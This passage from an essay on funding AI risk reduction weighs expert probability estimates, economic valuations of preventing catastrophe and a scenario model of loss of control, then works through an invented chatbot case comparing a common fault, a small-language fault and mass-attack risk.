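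The experts' estimates also need caution because the experts specialise in AI risks and have no record of accurate forecasting. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Some of the experts volunteered for the study, perhaps because they were already worried. Each rated only the risks in their own field, and 79 per cent lived in Europe or North America. They disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. An average of 21.5 per cent could mean that nearly all of them put the chance at about one in five, or that some thought it tiny and others thought it very high.

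Even with accurate probabilities, a funder would need to know what it costs to reduce each risk before dividing a budget. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends effort in proportion to expected harm. That is a poor rule when some risks are much cheaper to reduce than others. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what the practical efforts would cost, or which would work. The estimated probability of catastrophe from competition was about ten percentage points lower with those efforts, but a funder can't tell whether that reduction would take a million dollars or a hundred billion.

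### How much is prevention worth?

Economists have tried to estimate how much society should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe. Charles Jones found in 2025 that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year would be worthwhile, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society should spend at least 10 per cent of all consumption each year, even if the probability of catastrophe is about 1 per cent, which is at the bottom of the range among AI experts.

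The second estimate assumes that AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, that society discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, and that people are moderately averse to risk. The sum is still very high with less aversion to risk. But the calculation compares a future in which AI may be disastrous with one in which a good result is certain, so the payment buys complete safety, which nobody knows how to provide. The paper's conclusion that present underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal" follows only if extra spending would remove a good part of the danger.

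The US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million, which implies that removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $142,000 to the person who faces it. The next table gives the value per person for other risks, and for programmes that remove only part of the risk.

| Chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within ten years | Programme removes all the risk | Removes a tenth | Removes a hundredth |
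|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $142,000 | $14,200 | $1,420 |
| 0.1% | $14,200 | $1,420 | $142 |
| 0.01% | $1,420 | $142 | $14 |

If the average income is $60,000, spending 1 per cent of it for ten years costs each person $6,000. The programme is worth that in three of the nine cases. A tenfold error about how well the programme works matters exactly as much as a tenfold error about the size of the risk, yet public arguments about AI mostly concern the size of the risk. The table also applies a value that economists derive from very small risks to large ones, which people might pay proportionately more or less to avoid. It leaves out future generations, and counting their lives could make the upper figures much larger.

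Gan's model includes the effect of spending on risk, but its inputs are assumptions, and Gan presents the results as a scenario rather than a forecast. In the main scenario, AI development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. Half of what researchers learn about safety at the initial level of effort needs no computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of computing from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received, and the developer uses the freed computing power for safety mainly in the early months, the chance of losing control falls to 51 per cent. If the chance at full speed is instead 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

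In the model, extra safety work takes resources from customers or from the development of stronger AI, rather than from other safety work, as it would in an authority with a fixed safety budget. An AI company therefore doesn't have to neglect small harms to prevent large ones. However, the model can't help with choosing between the two kinds of harm, because it counts only the loss of control and would give no value to safety work that prevented a million minor injuries.

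### A small language and a mass attack

Two invented cases show how expected harm and equal treatment apply to an AI company. Suppose the chatbot with 500 million users gives medical advice, and a common fault in the advice kills 100 users a year. Another fault affects only the 100,000 people who use the chatbot in a little-used language, and kills ten of them a year. The chatbot also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use it to plan an attack that kills a million people anywhere in the world. The company can spend $10 million on any of three projects.

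| Project | Expected deaths a year now | Deaths averted by the first $10 million | Yearly risk to each person exposed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the common fault | 100 | 50 | 1 in 5 million |
| Correct the fault in the small language | 10 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Make an attack a tenth less likely | 100 | 10 | About 1 in 80 million |

Under the marginal rule, the company should spend on the common fault first. If each further $10 million halves the remaining deaths from that fault, the second $10 million averts 25 deaths and the third averts 12.5. A fourth would avert only about six, so the company should then turn to the other two projects, which are equally good value.

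If the company has only $10 million, the speakers of the small language have a serious complaint. Their risk of death is 500 times that of other users and exactly at the limit HSE suggests for the public. The argument from formal equality supports their complaint, but, as with rare diseases, it doesn't settle how many other deaths the company may accept to help them.

They still have a stronger claim on the company than a patient has on a health service, because the company created this danger and earns money from the people exposed to it.

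The company could also switch off medical advice in that language, which would cost very little and remove the unequal risk at once. But if good advice from the chatbot also saves 15 speakers of the language each year, switching it off would lead to five more deaths than leaving the fault alone. Sharing the cost across languages would be better. If the same $10 million corrected the fault in five languages of similar size, it would avert 50 deaths, as many as the first project on the common fault.

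Observing and mitigating may work badly for this group. Its ten deaths are less than a tenth of the total from the two medical faults, so a company that monitors only its overall failure rate could easily miss them. If its reviewers don't speak the language, they may not recognise a dangerous answer. The company would have to measure failures separately for each language and deliberately test in languages that produce few reports. This monitoring is part of the cost of equal protection, and the company has to do it before anyone can compare the price of safeguards.

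As in C, everyone shares the danger of the attack, so the argument from formal equality doesn't apply. The case for the third project depends on the probability of an attack, which is poorly known. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the first $10 million averts 100 expected deaths and the project comes first. If it is 1 in 100,000, the same money averts one expected death, and six successive rounds of work on the common fault would be better value.

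The Delphi study doesn't establish which figure to use. Its average of 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is equivalent to about 4.6 per cent a year, 460 times the chance in the example. But that average covers every AI system in the world and includes disasters that cost money and kill nobody. A company that used it as the chance of a million deaths from its own chatbot would greatly exaggerate the value of the project.

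The third project also protects people who may never have used the chatbot. Customers who receive bad medical advice can complain, sue or choose another product, so a company has a commercial reason to correct common faults even without rules. It has less reason to prevent an attack on strangers. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer who slows down to invest in safety falls behind competitors, while most of the benefit goes to society. The experts in their study gave developers and governments the main responsibility for nearly all the risks, and thought users and the general public were most vulnerable.

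Commercial pressure is also weak for the small language, because losing 100,000 customers out of 500 million would hardly affect the company's income. Companies may therefore neglect both failures in small languages, which affect too few customers to matter commercially, and failures that cause mass harm, since most of the victims would not be customers. To correct this, a regulator could limit the risk to users of each language. It could also require precautions against mass harm, because no company could pay for a million deaths afterwards.
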